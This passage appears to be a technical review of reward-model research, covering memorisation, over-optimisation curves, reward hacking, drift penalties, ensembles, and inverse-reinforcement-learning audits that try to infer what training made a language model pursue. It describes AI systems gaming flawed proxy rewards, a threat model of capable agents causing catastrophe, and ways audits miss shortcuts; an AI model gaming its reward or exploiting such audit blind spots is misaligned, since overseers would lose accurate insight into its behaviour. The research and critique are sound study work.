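A good reward model would use general rules for clear cases and memorise only the difficult exceptions, but Verhoeven and colleagues found almost the opposite. The models became very confident about training pairs where the rater had a strong preference, but did not get much better at recognising such pairs in held-out data. On PRISM, the difference between the rater's scores for the two responses contributed 0.35 to performance on training pairs but only 0.11 on held-out pairs. On Community Alignment, the contributions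 were 0.83 and 0.38.

Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation. Some of it may come from their study design. On PRISM, the training objective included the strength of the rater's preference, so training gave the models information about that strength for the training pairs but not for the held-out ones.

Community Alignment has no record of how strongly people preferred a response, so the researchers estimated this from how much raters agreed. If two people see the same two responses and choose differently, a reward model with no information about the rater must give their choices probabilities that add up to 100%. When both choices are in the training data, the average probability it gives them cannot exceed 50%, however much it memorises. This limit does not apply to pairs on which everyone agrees.

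A model with a single reward function can't distinguish disagreement between people from random error. PRISM pairs about controversial political topics tended to have middling scores whether or not the models had trained on them. More data would make the average preference clearer, but the model still couldn't predict either side's choices unless it also learned something about the person choosing.

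How researchers recruit raters can also matter. On Community Alignment, the models did worse on choices by raters with at most a secondary education, especially when those choices were not in the training data. Education level was not an input to the models, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these raters' English or in the topics they discussed. But almost all of these raters had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education.

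Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised a trait of this group. That seems doubtful, because each model was trained on about four fifths of the raters, including most of the second wave. A rule about the group should therefore have helped it predict the held-out members' choices. A simpler explanation is that these raters' choices were harder to predict from other people's, and the models learned each rater's choices separately. Education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, so the study cannot show which of them matters.

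### Cases that the data never tested

Other failures come from cases that are rare or missing in the training data. Only about 1% of PRISM pairs had one response in English and one in another language. The models did much worse on held-out pairs where raters preferred the non-English response, but no worse on training pairs of the same kind. They had apparently memorised the few training examples without learning when someone would want another language.

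Moving to a different dataset can introduce many such cases at once. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others of the same type, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They mainly studied weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from a smaller model's judgements. For comparison, they also trained eight-billion-parameter models on the datasets' own labels, which shows how well a reward model transfers when it doesn't learn from a smaller model.

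A Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 ranked 79.3% of new HelpSteer3 pairs correctly, but only 61.0% of pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. A model trained on Anthropic's data ranked 72.6% of the Anthropic pairs correctly. Across all 24 such transfers, accuracy was on average 5.2 points lower than with training on the target dataset.

This average combines a loss of 8.4 points between helpfulness datasets with a loss of only 2.0 between harmlessness datasets. On one of the harmlessness datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, models trained on either of the other two did three to seven points better than models trained on its own data. Training on a different dataset can therefore help, perhaps because its labels are clearer or its examples more varied.

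Le and colleagues cannot say which difference between the datasets caused the losses. Prompts average 565 tokens, or pieces of words, in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic's dataset. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's dataset. The labels also come from different sources, since people compared the responses in those two datasets but GPT-4 rated the ones in UltraFeedback.

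Some of the loss may come from differences between raters rather than from the model's mistakes. If the raters for two datasets wanted different things, a model that had learned the first group's preferences perfectly would still get some of the second group's choices wrong. Google's researchers faced the same ambiguity when a reward for one region's drivers did worse in another region.

Le and colleagues also tried to improve weak-to-strong training by adding a penalty that keeps the reward model's hidden representations close to those of the original language model, which may contain knowledge that is useful on other datasets. The penalty reduced the average gap on other datasets from 6.4 to 5.5 points. This removed most of the extra loss from learning from a weaker model, but the remaining loss was about the same as for models trained on the datasets' own labels.

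Transferring a reward model from helpfulness to harmlessness data could be even harder, judging by the length of the preferred responses. The longer response was preferred in 56% to 59% of pairs in the three helpfulness datasets, but in only 34% to 43% in the harmlessness datasets. A model that learned from helpfulness data to prefer longer answers, and relied on length alone, would therefore usually be wrong on harmlessness data. Le and colleagues did not test transfers between the two types.

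## Why can an accurate reward model still produce bad behaviour?

Held-out comparisons usually have the same gaps as the training data, so a reward model can be accurate on them and still score unfamiliar responses incorrectly. These errors matter when a policy is trained on the reward model, because training makes high-scoring responses more common, including some that were rare or absent in the data.

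A chatbot can fail in the same way as the planner in the first section, which valued 999 routes correctly but always took the one it overvalued. Suppose a language model has 1,000 equally likely responses to a prompt. The true rewards of 999 of them are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward model scores all of these correctly. The last response is useless and has a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores it 10. Only 0.2% of pairs contain the useless response, so the reward model ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly. A policy that maximises the score still gives the useless response every time.

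A weaker search does less damage. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the user receives the one with the highest score:

| Responses sampled | Chance that the flawed one is among them | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.01 |

The average true reward is highest with 31 samples. With about 700 samples, it falls back to its starting value, even though the reward model's accuracy hasn't changed at all.

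### When does a low error guarantee low regret?

Accuracy can also mean a low average error. This error is the average gap between a response's score and its true reward, weighted by how often each response occurs in the data. In the example, this error is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 0.01. An error-regret mismatch occurs when a reward model has a low average error but the policy that maximises its score has high regret.

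A low enough error rules out a mismatch if every response occurs in the data. A policy chooses a bad response over the best one only if the reward model's errors on those two responses add up to at least the true reward lost. If every response makes up at least a share p of the data, it follows that

regret ≤ average error ÷ p

In the example, p is 0.001, so guaranteeing regret of at most 0.1 requires an average error no higher than 0.0001. The actual error is a hundred times larger.

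The guarantee fails if we fix the error first and then let the data distribution vary. Suppose the average error is 0.0001 and the flawed response makes up one in 100,000 of the data. The reward model can then give that response a score of 10 and stay within the allowed error, and the policy will still give it every time. For any nonzero error, some data distribution makes a bad response rare enough for this to happen. Chatbots can write so many responses that nearly all of them have a probability close to zero in the data, so the guarantee is of little use.

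Most training methods penalise drift from the starting model, a form of regularisation. They maximise

average score − λ × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has drifted from the original. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become. If the original policy was equally likely to give any of 1,000 responses and the new policy always gives the same one of them, the KL divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Under this objective, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(score ÷ λ).

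With a penalty weight of λ = 1, a response with an original probability of one in a million needs a score about 14 points above the rest to make up more than half of the policy's output. If the starting model also generated the training data, overestimating that response by 14 points adds only 0.000014 to the reward model's average error on that data. Rarer responses need larger overestimates but add even less to the average. So for any fixed penalty and any fixed average error above zero, some data distribution allows high regret.

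A limit on the scores helps more. If all scores lie within 5 points of one another and λ = 1, no response can become more than exp(5), or about 148, times as probable as before. The one-in-a-million response then stays below 0.015%. But if many flawed responses together made up 1% of the starting model's output, the same penalty could let them reach 60%.

### Rewards that fail with a fresh agent

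Reward learning from comparisons often trains the reward model and the agent together. The agent acts, a person compares clips of its behaviour, the reward model learns from these comparisons, and the agent trains on the updated reward. The agent's success seems to show that the reward is good. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) by freezing the finished reward and training a new agent on it from scratch. They simulated the person's choices with the Bradley-Terry model, so they could measure true reward exactly.

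One test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run. The researchers let the original agent practise for between one million and eight million steps while the reward model was learning, and kept the number of comparisons the same. They learned ten rewards at each setting and trained five new agents on each reward. When the original agents practised for longer, they ran better, but the new agents ran worse.

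McKinney and colleagues suggest that once the agent had practised for a long time, nearly all the clips being compared showed good running, so the reward model learned little about how a beginner should improve. The original agent did not need that information because it had already passed through the beginner stages under earlier versions of the reward.

The other test used a small grid with two rooms and a doorway, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. Some fresh agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The original agents had spent most of their time in the inner room, so the comparisons hardly constrained rewards in the outer room, and the neural network sometimes gave a high reward to a square there. The researchers calculated the fresh agents' policies directly from the frozen reward, without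 trial and error, so a wrongly high reward anywhere on the grid could attract them. When they averaged five reward networks, every fresh agent did at least as well as its original.

These are simple tasks, and longer practice did not noticeably worsen the failures on the grid. McKinney and colleagues also point out that an engineer who only needs the trained agent can keep it and discard the reward. The failure matters when someone reuses the reward to train a more powerful agent, which is one of the main reasons to infer a reward.

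### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward rises and falls as a language model is optimised for higher scores from a proxy reward model. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained the proxies, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them.

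Gao and colleagues then maximised each proxy's score by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly further drift reduces it. For best-of-n, the gain is largest at d = α ÷ (2 × β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

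Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Policy size made little difference, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike those in the training data, such as answers far longer than any it contained. Ordinary random errors would not explain the fall. Suppose a score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. True reward then keeps rising, on average by half a point for each extra point of score.

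### How later work has revised the curves

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true reward. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general shape.

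The square root in the formulas is not a general law either. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived the exact gain in whatever reward the policy maximises under a drift penalty:

gain = λ × (KL divergence of the new policy from the old + KL divergence of the old from the new)

This equals a multiple of d when rewards are normally distributed, and they often are not.

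Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and M comparisons are available. A policy with a KL divergence of at most K then satisfies

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2 × p × M))

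Here p is the probability that a response is a suitable answer to a given prompt. A drift budget well above log(p × M) is wasted, because the comparisons do not contain enough information to use it. The limit also grows slowly because it is logarithmic. If p is 1, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest true reward reached, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the square root of log M when the labels were noisy. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, so some of the improvement may come from more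 varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

Their theory allows true reward to level off but does not explain why it falls. The proxy in their proof is the true reward averaged over a correct posterior given all the comparisons. Unlike an ordinary reward model, this proxy gives every policy an expected score equal to its expected true reward, so maximising the proxy does no harm on average.

Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward, so best-of-n sampling chooses the same outputs as it would with the true reward.

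Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways true reward can change as best-of-n and related methods optimise the proxy harder: it can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They present a theorem that the curve changes direction at most once, whatever the true reward is, but this is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy score and for the top 1%, and 0 for all others. Best-of-n then gives an average true reward of 0.41 with one sample, 0.63 with three, 0.29 with 25 and 0.99 with 500, so the curve changes direction twice. The result holds for best-of-n if the average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, which may be a reasonable assumption for many reward models.

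### Is any proxy safe to maximise?

The constant offset is harmless because the proxy and the true reward rank every pair of policies the same way. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines how often this happens. It calls a proxy hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward can't lower the true reward.

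"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each. This proxy is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy becomes hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen alone, even though the two are worth only 2.5 together.

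Even the first proxy is hackable if the robot can act randomly. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another cleans only the kitchen 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. The attic robot scores higher on the proxy, by 1 to 0.9, but the kitchen robot scores higher on the true reward, by 1.8 to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if all policies score the same under one of the two rewards. Restricting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly deterministic, does not help. If the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, some unhackable proxy always exists that neither scores them all equally nor ranks them exactly as the true reward does, but finding it may require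 knowing the true reward.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies differently, however slight the difference and even if no training run would produce those policies. The definition also covers harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot whose reward would not favour solving climate change. A hackable proxy could therefore mislead an agent, but will not necessarily do so.

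*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a different definition of hackability, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes as less strict. A proxy is hackable only if it correlates with the true reward for a reference policy, such as the starting model, and maximising it earns less true reward than that policy does. The flawed reward model at the start of this section still meets this definition, because its scores have a correlation of about 0.65 with the true rewards, but maximising them lowers the average true reward from 0.50 to 0.

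How bad the result can get depends on the agent's abilities. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that maximise a fixed reward for outcomes. It assumes, roughly, that pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill nearly always leaves the world much worse than doing nothing useful. Under its conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. An agent that acts randomly is safe, and one with the right intermediate ability does valuable work. How far this applies to real systems depends on whether their goals are close enough to arbitrary for the assumption to matter.

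### Drift penalties in practice

A drift penalty limits optimisation but does not correct the reward model's errors. In the 1,000-response example, λ = 1 is far too weak, because the flawed response still makes up 93% of the output. The best setting, about λ = 3.5, raises the average true reward only from 0.50 to 0.52, while best-of-n reached 0.94.

The difference arises because the penalised policy depends on the size of the scores, whereas best-of-n depends only on their order. The flawed response's score of 10 outweighs the penalty unless λ is so large that the policy barely favours good responses over mediocre ones. If the flawed response scored 1.1 instead, the best penalty would give 0.88. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show in general that the loss from using a proxy can grow exponentially with the size of its errors and with 1/λ. Khalaf and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Kwa and colleagues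 that drift penalties can fail when extreme errors are too common.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not increase the true reward reached at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that the penalty discourages all drift, including changes that would clearly improve the responses. They found that combining a penalty with better reward models worked best.

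### Ensembles and shared errors

Reward models with almost the same test accuracy can disagree widely about new responses. For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each, for a total of 25. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models built on different language models each picked the best of the same 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time.

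An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models in the hope that their errors differ. In the 1,000-response example, suppose five reward models each wrongly give a score of 10 to a different useless response. Averaging their scores reduces each 10 to 2, which is still higher than any correct score. It would take more than ten models to bring it below 1. Taking the median instead removes the error, because four of the five models score each of these responses 0.

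Taking the median or minimum makes sense only if the scores share a zero point, and comparisons do not set one. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. In their tests, the average usually did about as well as any other rule, which suggests that isolated, enormous errors were not the main problem.

Ensembles of five reward models improved the results, especially when the reward models were built on different language models. With best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by these ensembles beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for ensembles built on one language model and 85.3% for single reward models. With reinforcement learning, true reward fell least often under the ensembles built on different language models.

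An ensemble of reward models cannot detect an error that all its members share. Eisenstein and colleagues found five examples. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data contained lists, but about half of the chatbot's answers did after it was trained with an ensemble. When a summarization model was trained for quality, its summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When one was trained for factual accuracy, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

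Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach the same conclusion mathematically. A large enough ensemble performs as well as the true reward if its members' errors average out to zero, but adding members does not remove a bias they all share.

Bayesian reward models estimate uncertainty without training several complete models. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang et al., 2024) does this with Laplace-LoRA. Engineers often adapt a language model by training a small set of additional weights, and Laplace-LoRA approximates the range of values for these weights that fit the comparisons about equally well. It uses this range to give each response a bell-shaped distribution of possible scores. The method then subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, so an unfamiliar response needs a higher average score to be chosen. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) reports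 that this reduces over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling.

The errors that defeat ensembles are likely to cause trouble here too, because Laplace-LoRA covers only weights close to those found in training, all attached to the same language model. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that many methods underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where every plausible version of the reward model may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Worst-case planning over the remaining rewards has a related requirement, which is that the comparisons cover the relevant responses well enough. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 theorem by Zhu and colleagues in which, under that condition, a cautious estimate of the reward succeeds where the best-fitting one can fail.

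### Fresh comparisons on new responses

Collecting comparisons of the policy's latest responses adds evidence about responses unlike those in the old data. In iterated training, raters compare new responses, and engineers retrain the reward model and then the policy. This can also correct errors that a whole ensemble of reward models shares, if the raters recognise them.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to predict the benefit. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true reward should increase by

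β × d × log k

This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. The second round adds 0.69 × β × d, but the fourth adds only 0.29 × β × d.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF on a small language model with 410 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters, and each round used 1,000 instructions. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

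Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest round or a fixed-size sample from every round. The old comparisons still show which responses are bad, and a reward model trained only on the latest outputs may not learn this. A similar gap seems to have affected McKinney and colleagues' fresh agents.

Starting each round from the original language model was reliable but lost the progress of earlier rounds. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. All these results come from simulated raters whose judgements never change, so they do not show what happens when the new responses are better at misleading people.

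### Hedging at inference time

Engineers can also limit optimisation when the chatbot answers, without retraining it. In the 1,000-response example, they would draw only 31 responses. Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging and compare it to avoiding the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value.

Three methods let an engineer adjust how strongly sampling favours high-scoring responses. The first is to choose n in best-of-n sampling. The second keeps n fixed and picks among the samples at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be chosen. The third, best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of samples around a chosen average and returns the best. It has only one setting to adjust, and its results come very close to those of the ideal drift-penalised policy when the scores are evenly distributed.

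The HedgeTune algorithm finds the setting at which slightly more optimisation would neither raise nor lower the average true reward. It needs a set of responses with both proxy scores and true rewards. In practice, the true rewards could come from a stronger reward model that takes too much compute to run on every response.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses to a single prompt. With about 50 or more samples, choosing at random with a well-tuned preference for high scores earned about 10% more true reward than always taking the highest score. They also trained proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels deliberately reversed. Where true reward rose and then fell, they used hedging to find a setting near the peak. Where the proxy was misleading from the start, it was best to ignore it and use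 the original language model.

Hedging depends on the calibration data containing the failures it should prevent. In the 1,000-response example, a random set of 500 responses would miss the flawed one 61% of the time, and HedgeTune would then recommend as many samples as possible. Using one setting for all prompts is also a compromise, because a reward model may be reliable on recipes but not on medical questions. Measuring true reward separately for each kind of prompt would help, but requires more of the expensive judgements the reward model was meant to replace.

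## Can a language model's objective be inferred from its outputs?

Some researchers use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with a trained language model, rather than a human, as the demonstrator. They infer a reward from what the model writes to find out what training made it pursue, which may not be what its developers intended.

Text is a convenient setting for inferring an objective. Sun and van der Schaar describe writing as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token. These dynamics are known, deterministic and fixed, so the ferry problem cannot arise while a model only writes text. However, the prompts can change, and an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them.

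### Calculating a reward from two models

If training reached the best policy under a drift penalty, a response's score is λ times the logarithm of its probability after training divided by its probability before, plus a constant for each prompt. Implicit reward models use the same formula without the constant.

Suppose a chatbot answered a complaint politely half the time and curtly half the time before training, and politely 88% of the time after training with λ = 1. The formula implies that the reward for the polite answer was about two points higher than for the curt one.

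But the formula gives a reward for almost any two models. Even if someone changed a model's weights at random, the new behaviour would be ideal under some reward. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, this reward only restates the behaviour. An auditor wants a shorter description, such as "training rewarded politeness", that also predicts the model's behaviour on untested prompts.

An overly detailed inferred reward is especially dangerous in an audit of a language model. If all the test prompts are complaints, the model's answers fit both a reward for politeness and a reward for politeness only towards people who complain. People can see the mistake when a robot with the wrong reward drives into lava, but a wrong audit may lead its readers to believe that the model is safe, and they may then stop looking for problems.

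### Recovering a reward for non-toxic text

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested whether inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can recover a language model's objective from its outputs. They used reinforcement learning to train two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, so they knew what IRL should recover. Their method fits a reward that is a linear function of the original model's hidden representations, so that non-toxic text from the trained model scores higher than toxic text from the original.

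The paper reports that the recovered rewards classified labelled comments as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. The accuracies implied by its appendix are lower. On a test set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, the smaller model's reward correctly classified 99.2% of the non-toxic comments but only 50% of the toxic ones, an overall accuracy of about 75%. The larger model's reward correctly classified 74.0% of the non-toxic comments and 95.2% of the toxic ones, or about 85% overall.

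An audit should recover the reward that training used, including its mistakes, so human labels are also the wrong standard for it. The larger model's recovered reward agreed with the training reward on only 72.0% of the test comments. On another 14.6%, it matched the human label and the training reward did not, so it did not reproduce errors that an auditor would want to find. For comparison, a reward recovered from a failed run agreed with the training reward on 64.2% of the comments by classifying every comment as non-toxic.

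The recovered rewards were also sensitive to changes in wording that barely affected the training reward. When the researchers paraphrased a polite notice about deleting a Wikipedia article, the training reward rose only from 5.21 to 5.28, but the larger model's recovered reward fell from 18.28 to 7.75.

The better results seem to depend on idealised evidence. Joselowitz and colleagues drew their demonstrations, which they describe as perfect, from a pool of 1,500 sentences, half toxic and half non-toxic. When the evidence came from models whose training had barely reduced toxicity, the smaller model's reward identified none of the toxic comments in the test set, and the larger model's identified only 18.4%. An auditor has to work with the model's actual outputs, even if training changed them only slightly.

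Joselowitz and colleagues also found many rewards that fitted about equally well. They saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting and compared eight that classified comments well. Some gave toxic text large penalties, while others mainly gave non-toxic text large bonuses. The researchers regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the reward that suits a new project. But an auditor who wants to know what a particular model learned can't just choose the reward they prefer. The feasible set is probably wider than these eight suggest, since they all came from one fitting run.

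### The Alignment Auditor

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) keeps a posterior over rewards instead of choosing one. Yang and colleagues use Bayesian reward models similarly to make training safer, but the posterior in *The Alignment Auditor* describes a model that has already been trained.

For each prompt, the method pairs a continuation of about 20 tokens from the original model with one from the trained model. Each continuation is represented as a list of numbers, the average of the model's hidden representations over the text, and the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. The method assumes that the trained model's continuation is the preferred one, with a probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero. The method approximates the posterior with a separate bell curve for each weight, which ignores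 any correlation between the weights.

Bou and colleagues divide the pairs into five equal rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They then split the uncertainty about each prediction into noise, which would remain even if the auditor knew the reward, and uncertainty about the reward itself. The second part is the information gain that Mindermann and colleagues use to choose questions.

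Suppose two rewards are equally probable, and one gives a response a 90% chance of being preferred while the other gives it 10%. The overall chance is 50%, so there is one bit of uncertainty about whether the response will be preferred. About 0.47 bits of that is noise, and 0.53 bits is doubt about which reward is correct. If both rewards gave 50%, the whole bit would be noise.

The main tests used Llama models with one billion and eight billion parameters. The true reward was a toxicity classifier for detoxification and a publicly available reward model for helpfulness.

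| Measure | Detoxification, 1B | Detoxification, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained model's output from a pair | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| Ranks a good text above a bad one | 83% | 92% | 70% | 70% |

The result in the first row could not have been very high, because the original models wrote toxic continuations only about 12% to 26% of the time even on high-risk prompts, so many pairs probably had little difference to detect. A larger model helped considerably with detoxification but hardly at all with helpfulness, which is harder to define.

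Bou and colleagues also report that the predicted probabilities were reliable, but the average squared error they give, 0.053, cannot come from the same set of probabilities as the 24.8% error rate in the table. A prediction that favours the wrong output has a squared error of at least 0.25, so that error rate implies an average of at least 0.062.

### Planted words and retraining

To test the uncertainty measure, Bou and colleagues planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts, which should make the inferred reward more uncertain for the resulting texts. When they ranked texts by how much the reward varied across the posterior, a text from a prompt with the keywords ranked above one from a prompt without them 86% to 88% of the time. Ranking by the average reward gave 63% to 70%, and a toxicity classifier did little better than chance.

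They also found a correlation of 0.989 between this variation and a text's distance from the training data. The formula makes a high correlation likely, whatever the reward. Each feature adds its squared value times the variance of its weight, and the method first shifts the features so that typical training text is at zero. The variation is therefore a kind of distance from typical text. It should detect strange inputs, as it did with the planted words, but it would miss a shortcut present in all the training pairs, because that shortcut would be typical of the training text.

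Retraining is a more demanding test. Bou and colleagues trained the original one-billion-parameter model on the average reward from each round's posterior. With the first round's reward, the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from rounds two to five, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. Training for high scores thus exposed a flaw in the first reward but no comparable flaw in the later ones, at least on prompts of this kind.

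### What a shrinking posterior measures

*The Alignment Auditor* treats the steady narrowing of the posterior as a sign that the ambiguity is disappearing. But narrowing only measures confidence, and this method narrows the posterior regardless of the evidence.

Suppose a reward has a single weight, whose standard deviation is 1 before any evidence, and the evidence is 100 pairs of texts that differ by one unit of the feature. If the trained model wrote the text with more of the feature in 90 of the pairs, the standard deviation falls to about 0.29. If it did so in only 50, the standard deviation falls to about 0.20. The second posterior is narrower because, in the Bradley-Terry formula, a pair gives more information about the exact size of a weight when the odds are even. Bou and colleagues suggest that a widening posterior would warn of conflicting evidence, but with their prior and likelihood,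 a properly fitted posterior can never widen from one round to the next.

In their own comparison, a narrower posterior did not consistently improve accuracy. They measure the posterior's size by the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance matrix, which was −196 after single-round inference and −897 after five rounds. Accuracy on pairs went from 76.0% to 75.2%, although accuracy at ranking single texts rose from 80% to 83%. If both versions used the same pairs, exact Bayesian updating would have given the same posterior, and the difference would come from the approximation. The drop is also smaller than it looks because it is spread over many weights. The one-billion-parameter Llama model represents text with 2,048 numbers, so with one weight for each, the typical standard deviation shrank by only about 16%.

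If the features or the behavioural model are wrong, more evidence makes the auditor more confident in the wrong reward. Suppose the features detect swearing but not polite insults. With enough pairs, the posterior will narrow around a penalty for swearing, but its width won't show that the features miss polite insults. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that weighted sums of fixed features are restrictive and that weak features can hide what a model is doing.

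Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to reduce the ambiguity by focusing on pairs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They prove that requiring a larger gap between the scores in these pairs shrinks the set of feasible rewards. Any extra constraint does this, but it may also exclude the true reward.

Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL inferred a reward 0.71 away from the true one, on a scale where 0 means the same reward apart from units and zero point, and 2 means the exact opposite. The failure-focused version that classified toxic text best was 0.82 away, although the paper's text describes it as the closest. Versions that used toxicity labels to identify the failures were closer, at 0.63 and 0.67, but nobody has such labels for an unknown objective. The method still had some practical value, since retraining on a failure-focused reward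 reduced toxicity to about 6%, compared with 9% for ordinary IRL and 4% for the true reward.

### Finding reward hacking with IR3

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a similar contrast to look for reward hacking. For each prompt, they mix one response from the trained model with four from the original, and train a separate network to identify the trained model's response. The network's probabilities follow the noisy-choice formula, with β = 1 and the five responses as the options.

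If training reached the ideal policy under a drift penalty, the original model's probabilities cancel from this formula, so the auditor needs only samples. With one original response instead of four, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model that Bou and colleagues use, so their method is exact under the same condition. If training stopped short of the ideal policy, both methods infer a reward for which the model's actual behaviour, including any accidents of training, is ideal.

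Beigi and colleagues tested the method on a seven-billion-parameter Llama model trained with each of five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. The two rewards gave the same ordering for 84% to 88% of response pairs. The top tenth of responses under each reward overlapped by 89% to 93%, which is encouraging because reward hacking raises scores at the top.

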